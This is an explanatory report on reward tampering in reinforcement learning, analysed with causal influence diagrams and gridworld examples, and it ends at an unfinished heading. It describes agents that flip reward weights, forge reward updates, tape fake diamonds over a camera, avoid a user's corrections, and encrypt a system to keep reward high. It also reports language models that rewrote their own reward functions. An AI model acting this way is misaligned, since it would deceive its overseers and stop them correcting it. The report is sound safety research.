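# Representing the reward process as causal nodes in influence diagrams

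## Influence diagrams and the paths that reveal an instrumental goal

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent raises its reward by altering the process that produces it, without doing the task its designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program scores the results of an agent's actions with a number (the reward) and training strengthens whatever behavior increases that number. The scoring program runs on a computer, depends on sensors and often takes corrections from a person. All of these are part of the world the agent acts in, so a capable enough agent may be able to interfere with them. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine a reinforcement learner working as an automated system administrator. It finds that one variable in memory tracks its reward almost perfectly, pushes that variable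 far above its normal range, and then starts encrypting the system so that nothing can lower the variable again.

Whether an agent can gain reward by tampering depends on what its actions can influence and what its reward depends on. A *causal influence diagram* can show both. It is a directed acyclic graph of chance, decision and utility nodes that shows what causes what and what the agent knows when it acts. The *reward process* is everything that turns the state of the world into the reward number the agent receives. When the parts of this process are drawn as nodes, tampering appears as a chain of arrows from an action, through one of those parts, to a reward.

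### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also collect reward it does not deserve without interfering with the reward process. In the video game CoastRunners, the designers wanted an agent to win a boat race, but it found that it scored more by going round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats. The scoring was intact but poorly described what the designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, reward gaming or specification gaming. This report uses *gaming* for all three.

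The terminology is not fully settled. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploiting misspecified objectives and "reward tampering" for directly manipulating the reward channel. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with exploitable bugs, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. A bug in the environment could count as either gaming or tampering, depending on whether it lets the agent interfere with the scoring itself.

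In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a toy example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a gridworld, a small board of tiles. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The *observed reward* is the reward the agent receives, and the *intended reward* is the reward that the intended reward function would give in the same state. The two agree as long as the program works as planned.

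Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes a plus where the minus should be. An agent that pushes one diamond and one rock into the goal area then gets an observed reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0, which is an example of gaming. Now suppose the program is correct, but the board has a tile that flips the sign for rocks, and the agent steps on it before pushing both objects in. The observed and intended rewards are again 2 and 0, but this is tampering, because the agent changed the function that scored it. A gap between the two rewards therefore shows that something went wrong, but not whether it was gaming or tampering. To tell them apart, the analysis has to represent the scoring rule as something an action can alter. It does this with the reward parameter Θᴿ_t, a variable for the rule in force at time t.

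Some evidence suggests that the possibility is more than hypothetical. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks rewrote their own reward functions, without any training to do so. This happened in under one percent of trials in held-out environments, after a training sequence that may never arise naturally. Neither further training against gaming nor training for harmlessness eliminated the behavior.

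### Nodes, arrows and policies

Influence diagrams are an older tool for helping people make decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses them to work out what a machine that maximizes an objective would have an incentive to learn and to control. A *chance node*, drawn as a circle or rounded box, is a random variable that is neither the agent's decision nor its objective. A *decision node*, drawn as a rectangle, is a choice the agent makes. A *utility node*, drawn as an octagon, is a number the agent tries to maximize. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximizes their sum.

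Solid arrows run into chance and utility nodes and represent causal influence. A solid arrow from X to Y means that an outside intervention on X can change Y, but an intervention on Y does not change X. Dotted arrows, called *information links*, run into decision nodes and show what the agent can observe when it decides. The arrows may not form a cycle, so a quantity that changes over time needs a separate node for each time step.

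The graph gives only the structure. To calculate probabilities and expected utilities, the modeler also gives every chance and utility node a conditional probability distribution. This is a table with the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows enter it. Decision nodes have no such table. Instead, the agent supplies a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does, possibly with some randomness. The tables and the policy together determine the probability of every combination of node values, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total utility.

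The rocks-and-diamonds board is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A diagram of it needs just three time steps.

| Node | Kind | Parents | What determines its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁, the initial board | chance | none | the starting layout |
| A₁, the first move | decision | S₁, by an information link | the policy |
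| S₂, the board after one move | chance | S₁ and A₁ | the rules of movement |
| A₂, the second move | decision | S₂, by an information link | the policy |
| S₃, the board after two moves | chance | S₂ and A₂ | the rules of movement |
| R₁, R₂, R₃, the rewards | utility | S₁, S₂ and S₃ respectively | diamonds minus rocks in the goal area |

In an example with invented numbers, the diamond starts one push away from a goal area one tile wide. The floor is slippery, so a push moves the diamond with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. If the diamond is already in the goal area, a successful second push would move it out the far side. The rock stays out of the way.

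R₁ is 0 whatever the agent does. If the agent pushes at once, R₂ has an expected value of 0.9. At the second move the agent looks at the board and pushes again only if the first push failed, which gives R₃ an expected value of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The expected total is 1.89. If the dotted arrow from S₂ to A₂ is removed, the agent has to choose its second move without looking at the board. It then does best to stand still, which gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because pushing again regardless would lower the total to 1.08. The information link therefore raises the best expected total by 0.09.

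When the agent does not know the rules of movement, the modeler can add them as another chance node, with arrows into S₂ and S₃. The agent can then learn something about the rules from earlier boards, so information links from those boards to the later moves become useful.

### The path test

An *instrumental goal* is an event that the agent can cause and that in turn raises its reward. The agent can change X only if a directed path (a chain of arrows followed in the direction they point) leads from a decision to X, and that change can affect reward only if a directed path leads from X to a utility node. So influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility node.

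On the three-step board, the first move, A₁, influences S₂, and through it R₂, S₃ and R₃. Getting the diamond into the goal area by the second step is therefore a possible instrumental goal, by the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The starting layout S₁ is not, because no arrow leads to it from any decision, even though the agent would prefer a board with the diamond already in place. The Alignment Forum post *incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would like to control the weather, but whose decision has no influence on it.

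Some paths deserve less suspicion than others. If every directed path from X to a utility node passes through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence X is to get better information. The later action was the agent's to choose in any case, and altering X opens no move that was closed before. What X can change is how well the choice fits the circumstances. (The later action does have to serve the same objective as the earlier one. If it serves another, altering X becomes a way of steering it.)

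A variant with a dark goal area and a lamp illustrates the refinement. The agent can switch on the lamp with its first move without affecting the push. The lamp affects what the agent sees, which affects A₂, which in turn affects S₃ and R₃. Every path from the lamp to a reward passes through A₂. The agent expects a reward of 1.89 with the light on and 1.8 in the dark, so it has a motive worth 0.09 to switch the lamp on. If the second move is held fixed, however, the lamp has no effect on reward. By contrast, the board S₂ has an arrow to R₂ that bypasses every later action, so the agent has reason to control S₂ for the sake of the reward itself.

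The distinction goes back to Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, who separate incentives for direct control from incentives for information. Their example is a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system cannot observe how active the user is and relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. More physical activity would improve fitness directly. Better tracker firmware would help only by making the step count more accurate, which would improve the recommendation. The system also observes an estimate of walking distance, but this is computed from the step count alone and adds no information. An optimal recommendation therefore does not depend on the estimate, and there is no benefit in improving it. For this reason, one deletes the information links that an optimal policy does not need before looking for incentives to control what the agent observes.

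### Why a path means "may" and a missing path means "cannot"

The formal version of the test is a theorem in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X by comparing expected utility in two cases. In the first, the agent makes its decision D under an optimal policy. In the second, D stays the same, but X takes the value it would have taken had the decision been some other d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, expected utility differs between the two cases for some such d. In symbols, the condition is E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D], where U is total utility and pa_D is what the agent observes.

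On the slippery board, suppose the second move follows a fixed rule (push if the diamond is still outside), so the first move is the only decision. The optimal first move is to push, which gives an expected total reward of 1.89. If S₂ instead took the value it would have had if the agent had stood still, the diamond would be outside, R₂ would be 0, the second move would be a push, and the expected total would fall to 0.9. Because the two totals differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on S₂.

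The theorem states that a diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from D through X to a utility node U. The "only if" half has a short proof. If no path leads from D to X, the decision cannot affect X, so the substitution changes nothing. If no path leads from X to U, the substitution may change X but not utility. Neither step uses any numbers, so a missing path rules out the incentive for every set of probabilities attached to the graph.

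The "if" half is much weaker. A path means only that *some* set of probabilities produces the incentive, and the actual ones may not. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on every possible board, its total is 3 whatever it does, so it has no motive to move the diamond, even though all the arrows can stay where they were. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or which of two is stronger, a limitation that Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge.

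Changing a system's objective can remove a path from decision to utility. Suppose a recommender system chooses posts to maximize clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence the clicks. The opinions therefore lie on a path from decision to utility, so the system may have reason to change them. If the designers instead reward the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, no path to utility runs through the changed opinions. The system still has reason to pick posts the user would have liked.

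These conclusions depend on the diagram having the right arrows. An appendix to the longer version of *Agent Incentives* (2021) compares pairs of diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy, but only the fully causal diagram in each pair shows the right incentives. An arrow can also be missing because nobody thought of it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that Super Mario players have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use such a sequence to rewrite its score, but a diagram of the game as its designers understood it would contain no path for that. A missing path therefore rules out a motive only if the diagram is correct.

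Most tampering diagrams also contain more than one decision, which the theorem does not cover. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete graphical criterion for the value of information with several decisions, but leaves instrumental control incentives to future work. The usual workaround, also used above, is to fix the policy for the later actions, so that they behave like chance nodes, and apply the theorem to the first action. The absence of a path then still rules out an incentive, but the presence of one is weaker evidence for an incentive, because the path may run through an observation that any sensible later policy would ignore, like the walking estimate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, still reason one action at a time, using the theorem's criterion to show that an ordinary reinforcement learning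 agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained only on the reward for its current step has none beyond that step.

### Three texts

The analysis of reward tampering developed over three years. In a report finished in June 2018, Everitt and Hutter use causal graphs without decision or utility nodes. Green arrows mark the influence designers intend an action to have on the state of the world, and red arrows mark its unintended influences on the reward function, the reward signal and the observation. Everitt and Hutter represent "all causal relationships that can be influenced or changed by the agent" as nodes, then ask whether each node could mislead and whether the agent could modify it. The first question identifies gaming as well as tampering, so the report covers both.

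The first version of *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* superseded the report in August 2019. It focused on tampering and switched to causal influence diagrams, which mark what the agent chooses and what it maximizes, so a reader can identify a motive as a path in the diagram. It distinguished three kinds of tampering, which target the reward function, the user's feedback and the reward function's input. The 2021 revision, by Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, distinguishes two kinds, reward function tampering and input tampering. It treats the user's feedback as part of how the reward function changes.

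## The reward function as a node that changes over time

In the three-step diagram of the rocks-and-diamonds board, the scoring rule (diamonds minus rocks) is part of the probability tables attached to the reward nodes. The modeler fills in those tables once, and the agent can't change them because arrows can only point to nodes. The diagram therefore can't represent the tile that flips the sign for rocks. To include that tile, the modeler has to move the rule from the tables into its own node.

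### Turning a function into a variable

The way to do this is to split the rule into a part that stays fixed and a part that can vary. Everitt and colleagues call the fixed part the *reward functional*, R. It takes a state and a reward parameter Θᴿ and returns a number. Once the parameter has a value, what remains is an ordinary function from states to rewards. On the board, the parameter consists of two weights, one for diamonds and one for rocks, each either +1 or −1:

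R_t = R(S_t; Θᴿ_t) = (diamond weight at t) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight at t) × (rocks in the goal area)

The formula for the reward stays the same, but its weights can change. With weights of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, it gives the intended reward function. With +1 for both, it rewards anything in the goal area, and with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, it rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The parameter Θᴿ_t is thus a random variable whose values are reward functions, and R_t now has two parents, S_t and Θᴿ_t.

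Everitt and Hutter explain that the extra node is needed because an arrow in a causal graph stands for a relation that the modeler takes as given. If something in the world can change that relation, the graph needs a node to represent it. In their example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. If nobody knows exactly how the alarm responds, the modeler adds a node whose value is the alarm's response function, and the alarm then depends on the burglar, the earthquake and that function. The modeler can do the same if somebody can rewire the alarm.

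The burglar and the earthquake still have arrows to the alarm rather than to the function node. If their arrows went to the function node, it would have to represent their values as well as the function, and a graph that used the function several times would become unmanageable. For the same reason, the board S₂ still has an arrow directly to R₂, and Θᴿ₂ contains only the rule for scoring the board.

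Reinforcement learning agents often start without knowing what earns reward. A modeler can represent this with a single parameter node Θᴿ that has arrows to every reward and no incoming arrows. The agent can learn about Θᴿ from the rewards it receives but can't change it, so this node alone doesn't make tampering possible. Tampering requires a parameter that the agent's actions can affect, which the modeler represents with a separate node for each time step (Θᴿ₁, Θᴿ₂ and Θᴿ₃).

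The modeler must also decide how much to put into the parameter, because the agent cannot, by assumption, change whatever stays in R. On the board, the agent can change the weights but cannot make the reward depend on something else, such as its own position. For a real system, Θᴿ might represent the scoring program's whole source file and R the computer that runs it. The diagram would still not represent an agent that could interfere with the processor.

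In a later post on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Everitt and colleagues pair every node in a causal model with a node of this sort, called a *mechanism node*, which represents how the original node depends on its parents. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing the first and then retraining the system would change the second. For example, if people rewarded different behavior, training would produce a network with different weights. These arrows describe differences between training runs, whereas Θᴿ_t is an ordinary node within a single run, and the agent's action can change it before the next reward arrives.

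### What can change the parameter

The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues calls the resulting model a Markov decision process with a modifiable reward function. Besides the parameters for each step, it contains the intended reward parameter Θᴿ_* for the reward function the user wants. The observed reward comes from applying Θᴿ_t to the state, and the intended reward from applying Θᴿ_* to the same state. A conditional probability distribution describes how the reward function in force changes from one step to the next:

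P(Θᴿ_{t+1} | Θᴿ_t, Θᴿ_*, S_t, A_t)

The distribution of the next reward parameter depends on the current one, Θᴿ_t, because a reward function usually stays the same until something changes it. It also depends on the intended parameter, because the user's corrections depend on what the user wants, and on the state and the action, because they determine whether a change happens and of what kind. This one distribution covers both the agent's influence and the user's updates. No arrow runs into the intended parameter, so in this diagram the agent cannot change what the user wants. The first reward function, Θᴿ₁, may already differ from the intended one if the programmer made a mistake.

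In the paper's version of the gridworld, the agent can walk over one tile for each weight and another where the user stands. Every change there is deterministic, so the distribution reduces to a short list of rules.

| The agent's move | Diamond weight afterwards | Rock weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| onto the diamond-weight tile | opposite sign | as before |
| onto the rock-weight tile | as before | opposite sign |
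| onto the user's tile | +1 | −1 |
| anywhere else | as before | as before |

Two short paths now lead from the first action to the second reward. On the path the designers want, A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent moves the objects and is rewarded for the new board. On the tampering path, A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂, the agent changes the rule for scoring the board, and the board itself can stay the same. Tampering can also affect the third reward, along A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → Θᴿ₃ → R₃. Neither tampering path passes through a later action of the agent, so the agent may have reason to control the parameter to influence the reward itself, and not just to get better information.

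An agent can follow the tampering path without any concept of a reward function. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a gridworld modeled on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the rules are words on the board that the agent can push. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the most reward by pushing the word for reward and then collecting rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to do this. It collected more reward than an agent that scored its plans with the current reward function, but was much worse at collecting diamonds. Any algorithm that learns from the reward at each step can pick up this behavior if it can learn to predict how tampering affects the reward. The language models that rewrote their own reward functions followed the same path.

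### Flipping the weight for rocks

A small example shows how much an agent can gain by changing the parameter. The goal area holds one rock, and a diamond is one push away. The weights start at their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent has two moves, which always succeed. It can use each one to flip the rock weight, push the diamond in or push the rock out. The first reward, R₁, is −1 whatever the agent does, so the comparison needs only R₂ and R₃.

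| Plan | Rock weight at steps 2 and 3 | Observed reward, R₂ + R₃ | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the rock weight, then push the diamond in | +1, +1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Push the diamond in, then flip the rock weight | −1, +1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Push the diamond in, then remove the rock | −1, −1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The observed reward ranks the plans in exactly the opposite order from the intended reward. To find out how much of the top score comes from the parameter, hold both weights at their starting values and replay the same moves. The boards are unchanged, but flipping and then pushing now earns −1 + 0 = −1. The flip was worth 4, or 2 at each step. Without it, the plan goes from 2 ahead of removing the rock to 2 behind, so its whole advantage runs through Θᴿ. (Holding the weights fixed reproduces the intended rewards here only because the weights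 were right to begin with.)

The same substitution shows that there is an instrumental control incentive on Θᴿ₂. Suppose the second move is always to push the diamond in, so that only the first is a decision. The best first move is to flip the weight, which gives a total of 3. With the same moves, but with Θᴿ₂ set to the value it would have had if the agent had stood still, the total would be −1.

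Flipping early earns more reward than flipping late, because the new weight applies at every later step. The difference grows with the length of the episode. After another ten steps, the agent that flipped the weight first ends up with 3 + 20 = 23 if both objects stay in the goal area, while an agent that removed the rock and left the diamond in place ends up with 1 + 10 = 11.

On another board, the agent has no motive to flip the rock weight, even though the arrows are the same. If the goal area starts empty and no rock is within reach, an agent that pushes the diamond in at once and leaves it there earns 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that flips the rock weight first earns 0 + 1 = 1, because it uses a move to change the score for rocks it will never collect.

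A penalty in the reward function for touching the tile works only if touching the tile leaves the penalty in place. On the original board, a single deduction of more than 2 would then be enough, because flipping would earn less than removing the rock. But R₂ depends on Θᴿ₂, the reward function in force *after* the first move, so if that move can also delete the penalty, no penalty is large enough. Everitt and Hutter prove more generally that, for an agent that maximizes the reward it receives, any history with the maximum reward at every step is optimal, whatever tampering it involved and however severely the original reward function penalized tampering.

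The claim that a standard agent may want to tamper has one exception. If the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, no change to it can raise the reward, so the agent has no motive to tamper even though the causal path remains. This holds only if the reward function will stay that way. If the user is about to correct it, the agent stands to lose reward, so it can gain by preventing the correction. The automated system administrator that encrypted its system was in roughly this position.

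### Why a correction looks like tampering

Suppose the weights start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, as they do in the gridworld of the 2021 paper. In that gridworld, the user corrects the weights if the agent walks over the user's tile, but the agent can also go around it. On the board with one rock in the goal area and a diamond nearby, we can compare three ways for the agent to use two moves.

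| Moves | Diamond and rock weights at step 2 | Observed reward, R₂ + R₃ | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then push the diamond in | +1, −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Flip the diamond weight, then push the diamond in | +1, +1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Avoid the user and leave the board alone | −1, +1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The designers hope the agent will visit the user, and flipping the weight is tampering, but both actions affect the second reward through the same path, A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂. They also leave the rock and the diamond in the same places at every step, so the intended rewards are equal. Avoiding the user works through this path too. It leaves the reward function unchanged, but the agent's choice still determines Θᴿ₂, because a visit would have given it a different value.

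Real systems could easily have this structure. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. The genuine and forged updates arrive through the same channel. Everitt and Hutter also imagine a system that accidentally damages its reward function while improving itself, and this accident follows the same path.

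A change can count as tampering even if it moves the reward function toward the intended one. On the board with the wrong weights, an agent could step on both weight tiles and install the correct weights itself. That might do no harm in this case, but the designers were relying on the user, not the agent, to decide what the weights should be. An agent with a mistaken idea of the right weights could use the same tiles to install the wrong ones.

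In 2021, Everitt and colleagues addressed this by adding *intended-RF conditions*, the conditions the designers relied on when they set up the reward function (RF) and its updates. Formally, these are a subset of the state-action pairs, so each action in each state is either permitted or not. In the gridworld, the agent may not walk around the user or step on a weight tile. Reward function tampering is influence on the implemented reward function that breaks these conditions. Flipping the weight and avoiding the user are therefore both tampering, while visiting the user is not.

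The set of permitted pairs is not a node in the diagram and does not affect any probability or reward, so an agent that maximizes observed reward has no reason to stay within it. Two teams could draw the same diagram with the same numbers and still disagree about which moves are tampering, because they relied on different things. An ordinary Markov decision process has neither the conditions nor a part marked as the reward function, so it can't be used to determine whether tampering has occurred. In that model, the weights would be like any other feature of the state, and stepping on a tile would be one more way to reach a high-reward state.

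Stating the conditions as single pairs also limits what they can express. A rule such as "visit the user at least once every ten moves" depends on the agent's past behavior, so the modeler would have to expand the state to include the time since the last visit.

### Corruption functions and the reward signal

The update distribution replaced the older *corruption function* from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). This function takes the true reward in a state and returns the reward the agent observes there. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, the corruption function turns every true reward into 1, the maximum. Where the reward is not corrupted, the function is the identity, so the observed reward equals the true reward.

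A corruption function of this kind shows how much the observed reward differs from the true reward, but not why. The paper notes that one could equally well specify the true and observed reward functions and leave the corruption function implicit. It applies the same model to the boat race, where the corruption function raises the reward on the small circle even though the agent never altered the scoring. The model therefore doesn't distinguish gaming from tampering, and it has no variable for a reward function that the agent might change.

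If the corruption function could be anything, the agent could learn nothing about the true reward from the observed one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent observes 0.8. The true reward may be 0.8 with no corruption, or 0.2 with a corruption that turns every reward x into 1 − x. Both explanations fit every observation the agent could make. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that under these conditions, even the best policy has a worst-case shortfall in true reward at least half as large as that of the worst policy. Making progress requires assumptions about where corruption can occur, and one way to state them is to omit arrows from the diagram.

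A year later, Everitt and Hutter used separate corruption functions for separate parts of the reward process. One covers the unintended arrow from the action to the reward function, and another the arrow to the *reward signal*, the number that the reward function produces. In slightly simplified notation, the equations are:

reward function at t = C_function(reward function at t − 1)

reward signal at t = C_signal(output of the reward function at t)

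Both corruption functions also depend on the current state and action. C_function takes a reward function and returns another, as when the tile turns "diamonds minus rocks" into "diamonds plus rocks". The agent that forged a wireless update tampered with the reward function in this way. C_signal changes only the number that the reward function outputs. The system administrator that raised a variable in memory tampered with this signal, as did the experimenters who put electrodes into the pleasure centers of rats' brains, the procedure that gave *wireheading* its name.

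In this setup, nobody corrects the reward function after launch, so any change to it is unwanted and the identity function represents the normal case of no change. This benchmark fails once a user can make corrections, because leaving a faulty reward function unchanged may be tampering, as when the agent walks around the user to avoid a correction. The 2021 model therefore needs the intended parameter in its update distribution, and intended-RF conditions that define which influences are acceptable.

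The 2021 model also drops the separate arrow to the reward signal. The state and the parameter determine the reward, so Θᴿ_t has to represent both the scoring program and anything that happens to the program's output. Suppose that, on the board with the correct weights, the agent uses its first move to write a 2 into the memory cell that holds the next reward, and its second to push the diamond in. The program stays intact and computes −1 and then 0, but the agent receives 2 and then 0, for a total of 2.

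To represent this with the parameter alone, the modeler has to make Θᴿ₂ a function that returns 2 on every board and Θᴿ₃ the original function again. But Θᴿ₁ is not a parent of Θᴿ₃, so Θᴿ₂ also needs an extra component to store the original weights during the override. This representation makes a practical difference less clear. Reinstalling the scoring program would repair a flipped weight but would not stop an agent from writing to the memory cell.

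Everitt and Hutter distinguish corrupting the reward signal from changing the reward function partly by how long the effects last. Corrupting the signal affects one step, whereas changing the function may have a lasting effect. But duration is an unreliable guide. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which the reward reaches the agent through physical objects that the agent can push. The distance between two blocks represents the reward. To record a new reward, the system moves the offset block to the right distance from the base block's original position.

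Suppose the base block stands at position 0 and the true reward is always 1, so the system keeps placing the offset block at position 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 5, it reads a reward of 5, but the next update puts the block back and the reading returns to 1. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −4, it reads 5 now and after every later update, because the system still places the offset block at position 1. The second push corrupts the signal permanently without changing the function that computes the reward, because the base block's new position is part of the state and affects every later reading.

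A clear way to show the signal in an influence diagram is to add a chance node for the memory cell, with arrows from S₂, Θᴿ₂ and A₁, and let R₂ copy its value. Tampering with the signal then appears as A₁ → memory cell → R₂, next to the path through Θᴿ₂. An arrow straight from A₁ to R₂ would be less helpful because the path test checks for a variable between the decision and the utility node, and there would be none. The same arrow could also represent something harmless, such as the cost of fuel, since many reward functions depend on the action as well as the state.

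The extra node matters to someone who has to protect or repair the system, because a check on the scoring program would catch a flipped weight but miss an overwritten memory cell. It does not change the conclusion about a standard agent, which may have reason to tamper in either diagram. The conclusion also stays the same for an agent that scores predicted futures with its present reward function, because, as Everitt and Hutter point out, that agent's objective does not depend on later reward functions or later reward signals.

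## The input to the reward function as a node

An agent that scores predicted futures with its current reward function still depends on the data that function will receive. In the diagrams so far, the reward function takes the whole board, S_t, as its input. A real scoring program receives only data such as a camera image, a GPS position or a log file, and an agent that can falsify those data can earn reward without changing the program.

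Everitt and colleagues represent this with a partially observed Markov decision process, in which neither the agent nor the reward function has access to the full state. Each time step gets two new nodes. The observation O_t is the data that reach the reward function, and the observation parameter Θᴼ_t fixes how task-relevant features of the state appear in those data:

O_t = O(S_t; Θᴼ_t)

R_t = R(O_t; Θᴿ_t)

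If the scoring program stays intact, Θᴿ_t keeps its intended value, and any tampering must go through the input. The diagram no longer has an arrow from S₂ to R₂. On the path the designers want, A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, the agent moves a diamond, the camera image changes and the program counts the diamond. On the tampering path, A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, the agent changes how the board appears in the image, and the program counts diamonds that aren't there. A lasting change also affects the third reward, along A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → Θᴼ₃ → O₃ → R₃. Both tampering paths bypass the agent's later actions, so input tampering, like reward function tampering, may be an instrumental goal.

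Engineers have to test the two parameters differently, even though they look alike in the diagram. The scoring program takes a string of bits, so anyone can run it on a made-up image and look at the score. The relation between the board and the image takes a state of the world, so testing it means arranging real rocks and diamonds in front of the camera. For the same reason, designers can give the agent a copy of the scoring program but have no copy of the relation to give it.

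### A picture in front of the camera

It matters that Θᴼ concerns only *task-relevant* features. If it described the camera's full relation to the world, the rule would be that the camera shows whatever is in front of it. An agent that taped a photograph of a diamond over the lens would not change that rule, so Θᴼ₂ would keep its old value. The photograph would be part of S₂, and the reward would arrive by A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, the path the designers wanted, so the tampering would not be visible in the diagram.

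Everitt and colleagues therefore relate the input only to the features that matter to the task, such as the positions of the real diamonds. They define the relation, somewhat loosely, by intervention, as what would happen to the input if somebody changed the feature one step earlier. Removing a diamond from the goal area lowers the count by one if the lens is clear, but has no effect if a photograph covers that part of the view. The photograph changes the relation, so it belongs in Θᴼ₂. The state S₂ keeps the task-relevant features and everything else that Θᴼ₂ doesn't capture.

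| What the agent does | Does the camera still show what is in front of it? | Do the real diamonds still affect the input as before? |
|---|---|---|
| pushes a diamond into the goal area | yes | yes |
| tapes a photograph over the lens | yes | no |
| makes the camera replay an old image | no | no |
| turns the camera away from the goal area | yes | no |

The last row shows why the definition also needs an intended range. An agent that carries a camera changes the relation whenever it turns the camera, and its designers expect that. A change is input tampering only if it goes beyond the range they intended.

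The designers, not the physical system, determine which features count and how wide the range is. They wrote the reward function assuming that certain data would mean certain things. Like the intended-RF conditions, the range is not a node and affects no reward. Everitt and Hutter mention a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for seeing no dirt and points its sensors at the clean parts of the room. This is gaming if the designers allowed the vacuum cleaner to look anywhere, but input tampering if they relied on it to keep scanning the whole floor.

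Whether virtual reality counts as tampering with the reward function's input depends on which features are taken to be relevant. Everitt and colleagues list headsets as a real example, since people use them partly to fool their own reward functions about their circumstances. This assumes that the wearer's actual circumstances are what matters. If the relevant feature is how entertaining the evening is, the headset may make the evening more entertaining without fooling the reward function.

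A third example changed category between the two texts. A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination. Everitt and Hutter treated this as a misspecified observation function in 2018, while the 2021 paper lists it under input tampering. Either can be right, depending on whether the car changes the receiver. If the receiver always gives the wrong position in one particular garage, a car that parks there exploits an existing fault without altering anything. If the car has to put the receiver into a faulty mode, the mode is part of Θᴼ and the car has changed it.

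Gaming and input tampering are hard to tell apart because both leave the scoring program intact. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a specific kind of gaming, in which a tampered input makes the reward function give the wrong reward.

### Four fake diamonds

The example is another version of the rocks-and-diamonds board. The agent and the reward function share a view of only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a certain tile, it adds a fake diamond to this shared view. Another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

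A fake diamond earns reward only when it appears to lie in the goal area, so the agent has to tape first and then go and look at the goal area. The rewards below are for a board with one real diamond and a goal area large enough to fill the view.

| Situation | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| clear lens, real diamond visible in the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| four fakes, whole view on the goal area, real diamond elsewhere | 4 | 0 |
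| four fakes, half the view on the goal area, real diamond elsewhere | 2 | 0 |
| four fakes, whole view on the goal area, real diamond behind one of them | 4 | 1 |
| lens cleared by a fifth attempt, goal area visible but empty | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, resetting Θᴼ to its clear-lens value while leaving the board alone lowers the observed reward from 4 to 0. All of it therefore came through the observation parameter. The fourth row shows that once the fakes fill the view, the agent gains nothing by doing the task as well. (In the 2019 version of the paper the view has nine tiles, so the maximum would be 9.)

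Tampering takes longer than the task because the agent has to visit the tile four times, so in a short enough episode it has no incentive to tamper. Suppose the agent needs twelve moves to tape the fakes and reach the goal area, but only two to push the real diamond in. After 14 moves, an honest agent has a total reward of 13 and a tampering agent has 12. After 15 moves the totals are 14 and 16, and after 100 they are 99 and 356.

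The rule about the *most recent* view requires another arrow, O₂ → R₃, because R₃ depends on O₂ if the agent has looked away by the third step. The rule also lets the agent look at the goal area once through four fakes, walk away, clear its lens with a fifth attempt and keep earning 4 per step with perfect sight, as long as it never looks at the goal area again.

Everitt and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the whole history of observations and actions, which also adds arrows from past actions. A reward function with those inputs could reward only the intended moves on this board: one step up, one step to the right, then stop. But designers who can write down the moves can usually program the agent to make them, so they have little need for a reward function.

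### One camera or two

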